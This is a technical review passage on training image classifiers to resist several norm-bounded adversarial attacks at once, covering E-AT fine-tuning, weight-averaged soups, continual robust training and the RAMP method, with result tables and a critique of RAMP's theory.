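The models trained on L-infinity lose between 3.8 and 8.1 points of clean accuracy and between 2.5 and 7.5 points of L-infinity robustness. The models are now least robust to L1 attacks, so the best starting model changes too. Among the ResNet-50s, the one trained on L2 performs best after fine-tuning, and it was the only one with any L1 robustness beforehand.

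Besides E-AT, Croce and Hein ran only SAT on ImageNet, because the other methods take too much computation. SAT reached 19.4% union accuracy starting from Engstrom's L-infinity model and 21.1% starting from the L2 model. In both cases, its union accuracy was about two points lower than E-AT's and its clean accuracy about one point higher. A later re-run of the ImageNet experiment gave lower figures for E-AT.

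### L2 accuracy after fine-tuning without L2 attacks

Fine-tuning also gives a test of the geometric argument on ImageNet, where the hull only just covers the L2 ball. Croce and Hein also fine-tuned some of the same L-infinity models on L1 alone and on L2 alone, and their results can be set side by side. The table shows L2 accuracy:

| Network | Before | L1 attacks only | E-AT | L2 attacks only |
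|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 66.9 | 74.7 | 78.2 | 80.0 |
| ResNet-50 (Engstrom), ImageNet | 17.7 | 37.6 | 41.1 | 41.5 |
| DeiT-S, ImageNet | 40.1 | 42.9 | 46.1 | 46.1 |
| XCiT-S, ImageNet | 45.3 | 47.1 | 51.3 | 51.4 |

On ImageNet, E-AT gives L2 robustness within half a point of fine-tuning on L2 itself and three to four points above fine-tuning on L1. Training on L1 therefore provides some of the L2 robustness, and including L-infinity attacks adds more, as the hull account predicts.

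The result is stronger than the corresponding one on CIFAR-10, where L1 training from scratch already gave nearly all of E-AT's L2 accuracy. But each figure appears to come from a single run of one epoch, and a longer run might help the L2-only models more. E-AT also lowers clean accuracy. The XCiT-S reaches 68.0% after E-AT and 71.5% after fine-tuning on L2.

### How much the starting model matters

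The short run might work simply because the network has already learned to recognise CIFAR-10's classes. To check this, Croce and Hein fine-tuned a ResNet-18 from ordinary training, with 94.4% clean accuracy and no robustness at all, in the same way as the L-infinity model:

| Epochs of E-AT | Clean, L-infinity start | Union, L-infinity start | Clean, ordinary start | Union, ordinary start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
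| 3 | 82.3 | 41.2 | 66.6 | 29.8 |
| 5 | 83.0 | 43.1 | 70.6 | 33.4 |
| 7 | 83.1 | 42.6 | 72.1 | 35.6 |
| 10 | 84.0 | 42.8 | 75.4 | 36.9 |
| 15 | 84.6 | 43.2 | 76.0 | 40.0 |

After three epochs, the ordinary model trails the robust model by more than 11 points in union accuracy and nearly 16 in clean accuracy. Even after 15 epochs, it does not match the robust model's three-epoch results. The ability to classify is therefore not enough, and prior robustness in even one norm saves a great deal of training.

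*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) reports a similar advantage in a different setting, fine-tuning vision models on scarce data. Robust pre-training clearly performed best there when the fine-tuning budget was small, though its benefit shrank for larger architectures.

Fine-tuning an ordinarily trained model for 15 epochs takes 40 minutes and reaches 40.0% union accuracy, only 2.4 points below a full 80-epoch run of E-AT. Its clean accuracy is further behind, at 76.0% against 81.9%. Croce and Hein don't report a 15-epoch run from random weights, which would show how much the ordinary training contributes.

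When fine-tuning starts from a robust model, most of the gain comes in the first epoch. One epoch raised the union accuracy of Engstrom's L-infinity ResNet-50 from 5.0% to 42.8%, and two more added 0.6 points. The models trained on other norms gained more from the extra epochs, 2.0 points for an L2 ResNet-50 and 2.5 for the L1 ResNet-18. On ImageNet, two extra epochs raised the L2 ResNet-50 from 23.1% to 23.7%.

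After 15 epochs of fine-tuning, the L-infinity ResNet-18 reaches 43.2%, close to MAX from scratch, and its clean accuracy is higher than before. Croce and Hein note that this is much faster than MAX even counting the training of the starting model. Assuming that model took the usual 80 epochs, their epoch times give a total of about 4 hours, against more than 10 for MAX. But a full run of E-AT takes only 3.6 hours, so fine-tuning saves time over E-AT only if somebody else has already trained the L-infinity model.

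Fine-tuning also works on models whose initial robustness is not to norm-bounded attacks. Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) uses perturbations limited by LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look to people. A ResNet-50 trained this way began with 27.7% union accuracy, much higher than the L-infinity and L2 models of the same architecture. This made almost no difference to the result. After three epochs of E-AT, the PAT model had 42.3% union accuracy, compared with 43.4% for the L-infinity model and 41.7% for the L2 model.

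### Converting a model from one norm to another

The same short training can replace one kind of robustness with another. Croce and Hein fine-tuned the two WideResNet-70-16 models on a single new norm for three epochs:

| Training | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 90.7 | 65.6 | 66.9 | 8.1 |
| L-infinity, then L2 | 92.8 | 47.4 | 80.0 | 34.0 |
| L-infinity, then L1 | 92.4 | 33.9 | 74.7 | 70.2 |
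| L2 | 94.1 | 43.1 | 81.7 | 34.6 |
| L2, then L-infinity | 92.3 | 58.5 | 73.5 | 11.4 |
| L2, then L1 | 92.8 | 29.2 | 75.7 | 68.9 |

The L-infinity model fine-tuned for L1 has 70.2% accuracy under L1 attacks, nearly ten percentage points above the previous best model, a much smaller ResNet-18 trained without extra data. On ImageNet, one epoch of L1 training raised the XCiT-S's accuracy under L1 attacks from 2.7% to 33.9%.

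Conversion also removes robustness quickly. The L-infinity model loses almost half of its L-infinity accuracy when converted to L1. When converted to L2, its accuracies in all three norms are within about four points of those of the model trained on L2 from the start. Converting the L2 model to L-infinity changes it less completely, and it still has 6.6 points more L2 accuracy than the model trained on L-infinity from the start.

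Fine-tuning can add 62 points of L1 accuracy in 1,000 or 2,000 weight updates, possibly because networks robust in different norms use many of the same features, such as large shapes instead of fine texture, and fine-tuning mostly changes how much the network relies on each one. This explanation is an inference, since Croce and Hein measured accuracy and not features.

Two results support this explanation. An ordinary network, which presumably has fewer such features, takes much longer to become robust. The L2 model also began with four times the L1 accuracy of the L-infinity model but was no better after L1 training, so initial L1 robustness seems to matter less than something the two models share. However, the ordinary network was a small ResNet-18 that had to learn robustness to two norms at once. A fairer comparison would be to train an ordinary WideResNet-70-16 for L1 robustness for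 the same three epochs. A more direct test would be to freeze the early layers of a robust network and see whether retraining the last ones is enough.

### Averaging the weights of fine-tuned models

Models that come from the same parent can also be combined without any further training. Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, trained a WideResNet-28-10 on one norm for 200 epochs and fine-tuned copies on each of the other norms for ten. They then averaged the copies weight by weight. With θ∞ for the weights of an L-infinity model and θ∞→₁ for those of its copy fine-tuned on L1, the combined network, or "soup", has the weights

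$$\theta(w) = w\,\theta_\infty + (1-w)\,\theta_{\infty\to 1}.$$

Averaging two networks works only if their weights correspond. Networks trained separately can compute nearly the same function with their units in a different order, and averaging them would then combine unrelated units. Fine-tuning briefly from one parent keeps the units in the same order.

As *w* moves from 1 to 0, the soup gradually loses L-infinity accuracy and gains L1 accuracy. A user can choose the balance after training, whereas SAT and E-AT require retraining to change it. But the best three-model soup that Croce and colleagues found had a union accuracy of 42.0%, compared with 47.2% for training with MAX. The gap comes from combining L1 and L-infinity, where both SAT and MAX beat every soup. When L2 was combined with either of the other norms, joint training was no better than averaging.

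Croce and colleagues varied the soup weights of the three models in steps of 0.2, and the highest union accuracy came from a soup of the L-infinity and L1 models with no L2 model. Intermediate soups had the highest L2 accuracy, above that of the model fine-tuned on L2. So combining the extremes helps when averaging finished models as well as when mixing attacks in training, though a grid this coarse could miss a better soup with a small share of L2.

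For a fixed set of radii, averaging is a poor way to save computation. Even the two-model soup needs ten epochs of L1 training, while E-AT fine-tuning needs three epochs and trains directly for the union.

A straight line between two sets of weights is not the only path. *Bridging Models to Defend* (2023) and *Deep Adversarial Defense Against Multilevel-Lp Attacks* (2024) instead train a curve between two robust models, so that the networks along the way stay accurate under attack. The usual curve is

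$$\phi(t) = (1-t)^2\,\theta_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\omega + t^2\,\theta_2,$$

where the end points θ₁ and θ₂ stay fixed, *t* runs from 0 to 1, and the trainer adjusts only the bend ω. The end points no longer need a common parent, because training the bend finds a path around the region where a plain average would fail.

*Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) puts an L1 model and an L-infinity model at the ends of such a curve. On CIFAR-100, the networks near each end were the most robust to attacks in that end's norm, and L2 accuracy had two peaks in between. This resembles the results with soups, but Zhang and Wang trained the bend with MSD, which includes L2 steps, so the peaks are not evidence that L2 robustness arises without L2 training.

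They then took several networks from the curve as "experts" and trained a router that picks one for each image at selected layers. This raised union accuracy over their best baseline by 2.4 points on CIFAR-100 and by 2.1 on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The method needs two robust models to start with and multi-norm attacks throughout the curve's training. Zhang and Wang reduce the computation by updating only the most influential weights, but the method still requires far more of it than a few epochs of E-AT.

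### Adding attacks one after another

E-AT fine-tuning assumes that the trainer knows all the attacks in advance. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) studies a defender who learns of new attacks over time and fine-tunes the deployed model after each one. Training on a new attack can undo the model's robustness to earlier ones.

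Their remedy is a penalty on how far an attack can move the network's logits, the class scores before conversion to probabilities. For logits *h*(*x*) and a set of *m* images, they add to the loss a multiple of

$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{x'} \|h(x') - h(x_i)\|_2,$$

where *x′* ranges over the perturbed versions of image *x*ᵢ that the current attack allows. The reasoning is short. If neither of two attacks can move the logits far from those of the clean image, the logits under the two attacks cannot be far apart either, so the losses under both must be similar. Dai and colleagues turn this into a bound on the difference between the two losses. The bound contains the logit distances for both attacks, however, and training before the new attack appears can reduce only one of them. Whether the other shrinks as well is a matter for experiment.

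They trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with L2 attacks and then introduced StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly out of place; L-infinity; and ReColor, which changes the colours of the whole image. Each new attack brought ten epochs of fine-tuning. The table follows the accuracy under StAdv, which is the easiest to forget, and gives the final union accuracy over all four attacks. "E-AT rule" extends E-AT's weighted draw to all the attacks known so far:

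| Fine-tuning | StAdv, once introduced | StAdv, after L-infinity | StAdv, after ReColor | Final union | Hours of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New attack only | 54.5 | 11.2 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| New attack only, with penalty | 61.5 | 47.3 | 25.8 | 19.2 | 10.7 |
| E-AT rule | 54.3 | 48.1 | 44.8 | 29.4 | 7.0 |
| E-AT rule, with penalty | 65.1 | 61.6 | 58.5 | 34.9 | 9.7 |
| MAX | 58.7 | 56.7 | 57.5 | 36.0 | 18.1 |

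Fine-tuning on the new attack alone removes almost all robustness to StAdv within two stages. Continuing to train on the old attacks prevents most of the loss, and the penalty helps further. With both, the final union accuracy is about one point below that of MAX, with roughly half the fine-tuning time. Part of this gain comes from the initial L2 training, where the models with the penalty also used it. With the penalty, that training took 17.2 hours instead of 8.7, and accuracy under StAdv before any fine-tuning was 48.2% instead of 2.1%.

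L2 robustness behaves differently. After fine-tuning on StAdv alone, L2 accuracy fell from 69.7% to 45.5%, but it rose to 70.5% after the next stage, which used only L-infinity attacks. Training on L-infinity from scratch gives an L2 accuracy of about 59% in Dai and colleagues' own tests, so the network had evidently retained something from its original L2 training, and ten epochs on another attack restored it. This fits the idea of features shared between norms, and it means that a drop in accuracy after fine-tuning need not be permanent.

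The total training time depends on whether the defender needs a working model before all the attacks are known. Counting the initial training, the E-AT rule without the penalty takes 15.7 hours for the whole sequence and reaches 29.4%. Training from scratch with SAT on all four attacks takes 13.2 hours up to the best epoch and reaches 30.8%. With the penalty, the sequence takes 26.9 hours and reaches 34.9%, while training from scratch with MAX takes 61.1 hours and reaches 37.4%. On CIFAR-100 and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training from scratch did better than training in sequence, and Dai and colleagues say it is unclear which approach is best in general.

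None of their sequences includes L1 attacks, so it is unknown how well the penalty would protect L-infinity robustness while a model learns L1, which was the hardest combination for the soups. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (2025) still treats forgetting as an obstacle to this kind of defence, and tries to avoid it by using separate expert subnetworks for different attacks.

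## RAMP: tying predictions together and borrowing from ordinary training

Fine-tuning a model for a new norm starts to undo its existing robustness within the first epoch. Jiang and Singh designed RAMP to limit that loss. They took a ResNet-18 trained on L-infinity attacks, fine-tuned it for one epoch with each of three methods, and attacked it on the CIFAR-10 training images. The model lost much of its L-infinity robustness with both L1 training and E-AT. RAMP preserved more of it, and they report that its union accuracy was 14% higher than E-AT's and 28% higher than L1 training's. They don't say whether these are percentage points.

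Croce and Hein's fine-tuning runs showed that E-AT lowers L-infinity accuracy on test images by about four points for a ResNet-18 and about eleven for their largest network. L-infinity accuracy largely determines union accuracy at the usual CIFAR-10 radii, so a method that preserved more of the former could raise union accuracy by several points.

RAMP uses a pairing loss and gradient projection. The pairing loss encourages a model to make similar predictions under L-infinity and L1 attacks, and gradient projection mixes in weight updates from ordinary training. RAMP uses both when training from scratch but only the pairing loss when fine-tuning.

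### The pairing loss

For each batch, the trainer does the following:

1. It attacks every image twice with APGD, once in L-infinity and once in L1.
2. It selects the images that the model still classifies correctly under the L-infinity attack.
3. On the selected images, it penalises any difference between the predictions for the L1 copy and the L-infinity copy.
4. On all images, it adds the ordinary loss for whichever of the two copies has the higher loss, as MAX does with three norms.

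Let *p*∞ and *p*₁ be the class probabilities for an image's two attacked copies, *N* the number of images in the batch, and γ the set of *n* selected images. The loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max\{\ell(p_i^{\infty}, y_i),\, \ell(p_i^{1}, y_i)\} \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i \in \gamma} D(p_i^{\infty} \,\|\, p_i^{1}),$$

where *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which also appears in MNG-AC's consistency loss, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Jiang and Singh use λ = 0.5 for fine-tuning and usually λ = 2 for training from scratch.

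Take an invented example with three classes and a picture of a cat:

| | Cat | Dog | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction on the L-infinity copy | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Prediction on the L1 copy | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The model classifies the L-infinity copy correctly, so this image is in γ. Its divergence is

$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.3} + 0.3 \ln\frac{0.3}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.2} = 0.416 - 0.153 - 0.069 = 0.193.$$

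The ordinary losses are −ln 0.6 = 0.51 for the L-infinity copy and −ln 0.3 = 1.20 for the L1 copy, so the maximum is 1.20. With λ = 2, the penalty adds 0.39. If the model had classified the L-infinity copy as a dog, the image would not be in γ, because pulling the L1 prediction towards a wrong answer would train the model to make the same mistake.

In this example, the penalty and the ordinary loss both raise the cat score on the L1 copy. The penalty mainly gives more weight to images that the model classifies correctly under the L-infinity attack but not under the L1 attack. Focusing on these images makes sense because each needs only one correction to count towards union accuracy.

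The penalty can also be counterproductive. When the L1 attack is weaker than the L-infinity attack on an image, the L1 prediction is more confident, and the penalty lowers its confidence towards that of the L-infinity prediction.

The divergence depends on both predictions, so in the cat example it shrinks if the L1 prediction improves or if the L-infinity prediction gets worse. The maximum doesn't prevent the L-infinity prediction from getting worse, because it selects only the L1 copy of this image for training. Jiang and Singh describe the penalty as pushing the L1 prediction towards the L-infinity one. Treating the L-infinity prediction as a constant when computing gradients would enforce that direction, but the published algorithm doesn't specify this.

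The norm that the starting model was trained on, either L-infinity or L1, comes first in the order.

### Gradient projection

Ordinary training can help adversarial training. When Jiang and Singh trained a network on unperturbed images for 50 epochs before starting L-infinity training, it reached higher clean and robust accuracy than one that started L-infinity training from random weights. Gradient projection is meant to provide a similar benefit throughout training.

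At the start of each epoch, the trainer makes two copies of the network. It trains one for an epoch on unperturbed images and the other for an epoch on attacked images, using the pairing loss. The resulting changes in the weights are the ordinary update *g*ₙ and the adversarial update *g*ₐ. For each layer *l*, the trainer computes the cosine of the angle between the two updates and keeps a matching share of the ordinary one:

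$$h^l = \max\{\cos(g_n^l, g_a^l),\, 0\}\; g_n^l.$$

It then returns to the weights θ from the start of the epoch and moves them by a mixture of the two:

$$\theta^l \leftarrow \theta^l + \beta\, h^l + (1-\beta)\, g_a^l.$$

Jiang and Singh set β to 0.5.

Suppose a layer has two weights, with an ordinary update of (0.4, 0) and an adversarial update of (0.3, 0.4). The updates have lengths 0.4 and 0.5, so their cosine similarity is 0.12/(0.4 × 0.5) = 0.6. The trainer scales the ordinary update by 0.6 to get (0.24, 0), then averages it with the adversarial update, so the layer moves by (0.27, 0.20). If the two updates had pointed in opposing directions, the trainer would have discarded the ordinary update and moved the layer by half the adversarial update, (0.15, 0.20).

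When a ResNet-18 was trained against L-infinity attacks alone, gradient projection raised robust accuracy from 47.4% to 48.3% and clean accuracy from 84.2% to 84.5%. Adding 40 epochs of ordinary training beforehand raised clean accuracy to 84.9% and left robust accuracy unchanged. These differences are small, and Jiang and Singh don't report how much results varied between runs. Croce and Hein reached 48.1% robust accuracy on the same architecture without gradient projection, but they kept the best epoch of each run, while Jiang and Singh kept the last.

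The half step may explain part of the gain. Taking half of an epoch's update puts the weights midway between their values before and after it, and averaging weights over a training run can improve a network by itself. Jiang and Singh don't report a run with the half step and nothing added from ordinary training, which would measure this effect.

### What the error theorem says

Jiang and Singh also give a theoretical reason for gradient projection. Their theorem concerns sampling noise. Let *g*ₐ now stand for the ideal adversarial gradient, which would take unlimited data to compute, and ĝₐ for the gradient measured on the training images. The ordinary gradient ĝₙ also comes from the training images. Plain adversarial training follows ĝₐ, so its expected squared error is

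$$\Delta^2_{AT} = \mathbb{E}\,\|g_a - \hat g_a\|^2.$$

The version of gradient projection in the theorem uses (1 − β)ĝₐ plus β times the projection of ĝₐ onto the line through ĝₙ. This leaves the part of ĝₐ along that line unchanged, because the weights 1 − β and β add up to one, and multiplies the perpendicular part by 1 − β.

A network has millions of weights, so almost all the noise is at right angles to any single direction, and its squared size shrinks by (1 − β)². But the method also throws away a share β of the true gradient at right angles to ĝₙ. The expected squared error is therefore about

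$$\Delta^2_{GP} \approx (1-\beta)^2\, \mathbb{E}\,\|g_a - \hat g_a\|^2 + \beta^2 \bar\tau^2 \|g_a - \hat g_n\|^2.$$

Here τ̄ is the (root-mean-square) sine of the angle between ĝₙ and *g*ₐ − ĝₙ. Multiplied by the length of *g*ₐ − ĝₙ, it gives the distance from *g*ₐ to the line through ĝₙ. Subtracting one error from the other gives the theorem:

$$\Delta^2_{AT} - \Delta^2_{GP} \approx \beta(2-\beta)\, \mathbb{E}\,\|g_a - \hat g_a\|^2 - \beta^2 \bar\tau^2 \|g_a - \hat g_n\|^2.$$

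Gradient projection has the smaller error if the right-hand side is positive. With β = 0.5, the coefficients are 0.75 and 0.25. Jiang and Singh estimated the other quantities for a ResNet-18. At epoch 5, the noise term is 4.6 × 10⁻⁸, ‖*g*ₐ − ĝₙ‖² is 7 × 10⁻⁴ and τ̄ is 0.0071. This gives

$$0.75 \times 4.6 \times 10^{-8} - 0.25 \times 0.0071^2 \times 7 \times 10^{-4} = 3.45 \times 10^{-8} - 0.88 \times 10^{-8} \approx 2.6 \times 10^{-8}.$$

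The paper reports 2.53 × 10⁻⁸, which agrees apart from rounding. This error is very small, but it is about 55% of the error of plain adversarial training.

Part of the argument is that 0.75 is larger than 0.25, but comparing the coefficients is not enough because ‖*g*ₐ − ĝₙ‖² is about 15,000 times the noise term. The result therefore depends on τ̄ being very small. At epoch 5, gradient projection would do worse than plain adversarial training if τ̄ were above 0.014, twice the estimate. At epoch 60, the limit is 0.0050 and the estimate is 0.0030.

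A sine of 0.0071 corresponds to an angle of 0.4 degrees from the line. This estimate can be right only if the adversarial and ordinary gradients lie almost on one line, or if the ideal adversarial gradient is very short compared with the ordinary one. Either would be surprising for two competing kinds of training, so the estimate is worth checking independently.

### Gaps between the theory and the algorithm

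The formula in the theorem is not the one in the algorithm. The projection of ĝₐ onto the line through ĝₙ is

$$\cos(\hat g_n, \hat g_a)\, \frac{\|\hat g_a\|}{\|\hat g_n\|}\, \hat g_n,$$

but the algorithm uses the cosine times ĝₙ and leaves out the ratio of lengths. It therefore adds ‖ĝₙ‖/‖ĝₐ‖ times what the theorem assumes. In the two-weight example, the true projection is (0.3, 0), and the algorithm uses (0.24, 0). If the ordinary update were (0.1, 0), the projection would still be (0.3, 0), but the algorithm would use only (0.06, 0).

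When the lengths differ, the part of ĝₐ along the line changes. With β = 0.5 and an ordinary update half as long as the adversarial one, that part shrinks by a quarter. The theorem doesn't include the resulting error, which could outweigh a gain of 10⁻⁸ even when the lengths differ only slightly. Jiang and Singh don't report the ratio of lengths. The algorithm also works on each layer separately, using the weight changes from a whole epoch, whereas the theorem uses a single gradient for the whole network.

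They go on to argue that a smaller error leads to better convergence. Their proof has a more serious problem. Let θₜ be the weights at step *t*, *D*ₜ the adversarial examples made against those weights, and *L* the average loss. The proof assumes that at every step

$$L_{D_t}(\theta_t) \le L_{D_{t-1}}(\theta_t),$$

so that the model's loss on fresh adversarial examples is no higher than its loss on those made against its previous weights. Jiang and Singh justify this by noting that the fresh examples come after one more step of optimisation.

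But an attack searches for the perturbation that gives the current model the highest loss. The older examples lie in the same ball, so a perfect attack's fresh examples would have a loss at least as high as theirs. For a perfect attack, the assumption holds only when the two losses are equal. With a weaker attack, the inequality may sometimes hold, but the proof needs it at every step to link the improvements together, and nothing guarantees that.

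The experimental results don't depend on this proof. The error comparison doesn't use the assumption, so the formula above still describes a single step of the idealised method.

### Choosing the two norms

RAMP saves one attack per batch compared with MAX by training on only two norms, so the trainer has to choose which norm to leave out. In the preprint, Jiang and Singh compute the volume of each ball and keep the two largest. They reason that an attacker with a larger ball has more room to search. For images with *d* values, the volumes are

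$$V_\infty = (2\epsilon_\infty)^d, \qquad V_2 = \frac{\pi^{d/2}}{\Gamma(d/2+1)}\,\epsilon_2^d, \qquad V_1 = \frac{(2\epsilon_1)^d}{d!}.$$

With *d* = 3,072, the volumes are too small to write out, so the table gives their natural logarithms. It covers the usual CIFAR-10 radii and the two other sets of radii for which Jiang and Singh name a pair, also listed in Jiang and Singh's conference slides:

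| L1, L2 and L-infinity radii | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Two largest | Pair they name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 0.5, 8/255 | −8,505 | −10,109 | −11,838 | L-infinity, L2 | L-infinity, L1 |
| 12, 0.5, 2/255 | −12,764 | −10,109 | −11,838 | L2, L1 | L2, L1 |
| 12, 1.5, 8/255 | −8,505 | −6,734 | −11,838 | L2, L-infinity | L2, L-infinity |

The volume rule selects the pair named in the paper at the two unusual sets of radii, but at the usual radii it would leave out L1. It would select L-infinity and L1 only if the L2 radius were below about 0.28 or the L1 radius were above about 21. The volumes rank in the same order at the usual ImageNet radii as at the usual CIFAR-10 radii.

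In high dimensions, volume is a poor guide to an attack's strength. A random point in the L1 ball changes each of the 3,072 values by about 1/255 on average, which would rarely fool a model. An L1 attack works by changing a few values strongly, which puts it near the tips of the ball, where there is almost no volume.

The published version of the paper replaces the volume rule. Jiang and Singh compare the robust accuracy of models trained on a single norm, each evaluated in its own norm, and pair the two norms with the lowest robust accuracy. Croce and Hein's single-norm models have 48.1% in L-infinity, 59.5% in L1 and 68.7% in L2, so the rule selects L-infinity and L1.

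A better reason for that pair is that, at the usual CIFAR-10 radii, the convex hull of the L1 and L-infinity balls covers the whole L2 ball. Geometry also supports leaving out L-infinity when its radius is 2/255. The corners of that L-infinity ball are 0.43 from the centre in L2 distance, so the L2 ball contains all of it. This makes the omission safe for any classifier, affine or not.

At an L2 radius of 1.5, the L2 ball doesn't fit inside the hull, so training has to include L2 attacks. The geometry doesn't guarantee that training can leave out L1 attacks, since one that changes twelve values by 1 has an L2 size of about 3.5, well beyond 1.5. Still, the earlier results showed that RAMP withstands many L1 attacks at these radii.

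### Results on a small network

Jiang and Singh trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with RAMP from scratch and by fine-tuning an L-infinity model for three epochs. They ran each setting five times and tested with AutoAttack. The figures for the other methods come from Croce and Hein (all values are percentages):

| Training | Method | Clean | L-infinity | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | E-AT, uniform | 82.2 ± 1.8 | 42.7 ± 0.7 | 53.6 ± 0.1 | 42.4 ± 0.6 |
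| From scratch | MAX | 80.4 ± 0.5 | 45.7 ± 0.9 | 48.6 ± 0.8 | 44.0 ± 0.7 |
| From scratch | RAMP, λ = 2 | 82.1 ± 0.3 | 45.5 ± 0.3 | 48.4 ± 0.2 | 44.0 ± 0.2 |
| From scratch | RAMP, λ = 5 | 81.2 ± 0.3 | 46.0 ± 0.5 | 48.3 ± 0.6 | 44.6 ± 0.6 |
| Fine-tuned | E-AT | 82.7 ± 0.4 | 44.3 ± 0.6 | 48.7 ± 0.5 | 42.2 ± 0.8 |
| Fine-tuned | MAX | 82.2 ± 0.3 | 45.2 ± 0.4 | 46.1 ± 0.4 | 42.2 ± 0.6 |
| Fine-tuned | MSD | 82.2 ± 0.4 | 44.9 ± 0.3 | 47.2 ± 0.6 | 42.6 ± 0.2 |
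| Fine-tuned | RAMP, λ = 0.5 | 81.5 ± 0.1 | 45.5 ± 0.2 | 47.0 ± 0.1 | 42.9 ± 0.2 |
| Fine-tuned | RAMP, λ = 1.5 | 81.1 ± 0.2 | 45.4 ± 0.3 | 47.2 ± 0.1 | 43.1 ± 0.2 |

Trained from scratch, RAMP reaches a best union accuracy of 44.6%, 0.6 points above MAX. That gap is about as large as the spread between runs, so it could be chance. The gain in clean accuracy is clearer. With λ = 2, RAMP matches MAX's union accuracy with 1.7 points higher clean accuracy, and it runs two attacks per batch instead of three.

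The same trade-off appears in fine-tuning, where RAMP's union accuracy is 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than E-AT's and its clean accuracy is 1.2 to 1.6 points lower. (The paper lists 38.5% union accuracy for the L-infinity model before fine-tuning, next to 7.7% in L1, which is impossible.)

Longer fine-tuning helps RAMP more than E-AT:

| Epochs | Clean, E-AT | Union, E-AT | Clean, RAMP | Union, RAMP |
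|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83.0 | 43.1 | 81.7 | 43.6 |
| 7 | 83.1 | 42.6 | 82.1 | 43.8 |
| 10 | 84.0 | 42.8 | 82.5 | 44.6 |
| 15 | 84.6 | 43.2 | 83.0 | 44.9 |

After 15 epochs, the fine-tuned RAMP model has slightly higher union accuracy than one trained from scratch, and its clean accuracy is nearly two points higher. So if an L-infinity model is already available, there is little reason to run full RAMP training on this network.

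On a WideResNet-28-10 trained from scratch, RAMP reached 44.6% union accuracy, or 45.8% with the TRADES loss. Both are higher than the 44.0% Jiang and Singh got when they ran E-AT themselves, but lower than the 46.4% for E-AT and 47.4% for MAX that Croce and Hein reported.

### Results on larger networks

Jiang and Singh fine-tuned larger L-infinity models with E-AT and with RAMP, for three epochs on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet. They tested on all the test images of both datasets. Each cell gives the result for E-AT and then for RAMP:

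| Network | Clean | L-infinity | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 85.3, 84.3 | 46.5, 47.0 | 45.3, 46.5 | 41.6, 43.3 |
| WideResNet-34-20, CIFAR-10 | 87.8, 87.1 | 49.0, 49.7 | 49.8, 50.4 | 45.1, 46.9 |
| WideResNet-28-10 (Carmon), CIFAR-10 | 89.3, 89.2 | 51.8, 55.9 | 53.3, 55.7 | 47.9, 52.7 |
| WideResNet-28-10 (Gowal), CIFAR-10 | 89.8, 89.4 | 54.4, 55.9 | 56.0, 56.0 | 50.5, 52.9 |
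| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 89.6, 90.6 | 54.4, 54.7 | 58.0, 57.9 | 51.6, 53.3 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 58.2, 55.6 | 26.9, 25.1 | 18.8, 22.4 | 17.8, 20.9 |
| XCiT-S, ImageNet | 68.4, 66.0 | 38.1, 35.7 | 23.8, 30.0 | 23.4, 29.1 |

RAMP has the higher union accuracy in all seven rows, by 1.7 to 5.7 points. Its best results, 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet, were records at the time.

The WideResNet-70-16 results are the best evidence that the pairing loss works as intended. RAMP's L-infinity and L1 accuracies are within 0.3 points of E-AT's, but its union accuracy is 1.7 points higher. The two attacks must therefore fool more of the same images, as expected from a loss that makes the model's predictions under the two attacks agree.

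On ImageNet, the gains come instead from L1, the weakest norm there. RAMP raises L1 accuracy by 3.6 points on the ResNet-50 and 6.2 on the XCiT-S, but lowers L-infinity accuracy by about two points on each. This is the reverse of the problem RAMP was meant to solve, where training on L1 destroys L-infinity robustness. The maximum in the loss probably explains the shift, since it focuses training on whichever attack does more damage, whereas E-AT splits its batches fairly evenly.

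Clean accuracy also falls by more than two points on ImageNet. The XCiT-S model's clean accuracy was 72.8% before fine-tuning and 66.0% after RAMP. On CIFAR-10, switching from E-AT to RAMP changes clean accuracy by between −1.0 and +1.0 points. Jiang and Singh acknowledge the losses and add that union accuracy sometimes improves slightly while clean accuracy and single-norm robustness drop.

Their CIFAR-10 results don't support their claim that RAMP helps more as the model becomes larger. The gain is 1.7 points on both the ResNet-50 and the much larger WideResNet-70-16. The largest gain, 4.8 points, is on one WideResNet-28-10, and another gains only half as much.

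RAMP's lead on ImageNet also depends on which E-AT results it is compared with. Croce and Hein reported 26.7% for E-AT on the XCiT-S and 21.7% on the ResNet-50. Against those figures, RAMP is 2.4 points ahead on the XCiT-S and 0.8 points behind on the ResNet-50.

### Which parts of RAMP matter

The exact form of the pairing loss matters little. Jiang and Singh replaced the divergence with the squared difference between the two predictions, and then with a penalty based on the cosine between them. In fine-tuning with λ = 1.5, the results were:

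| Pairing loss | Clean | L-infinity | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 80.9 | 45.5 | 47.3 | 43.1 |
| Squared difference | 80.4 | 45.6 | 47.6 | 43.5 |
| Cosine | 81.6 | 45.4 | 47.0 | 42.9 |

The losses that give higher union accuracy also give lower clean accuracy. Increasing λ lowers clean accuracy too, so the differences between losses may reflect how strongly each one pulls the predictions together. Jiang and Singh note that each loss may have its own best λ.

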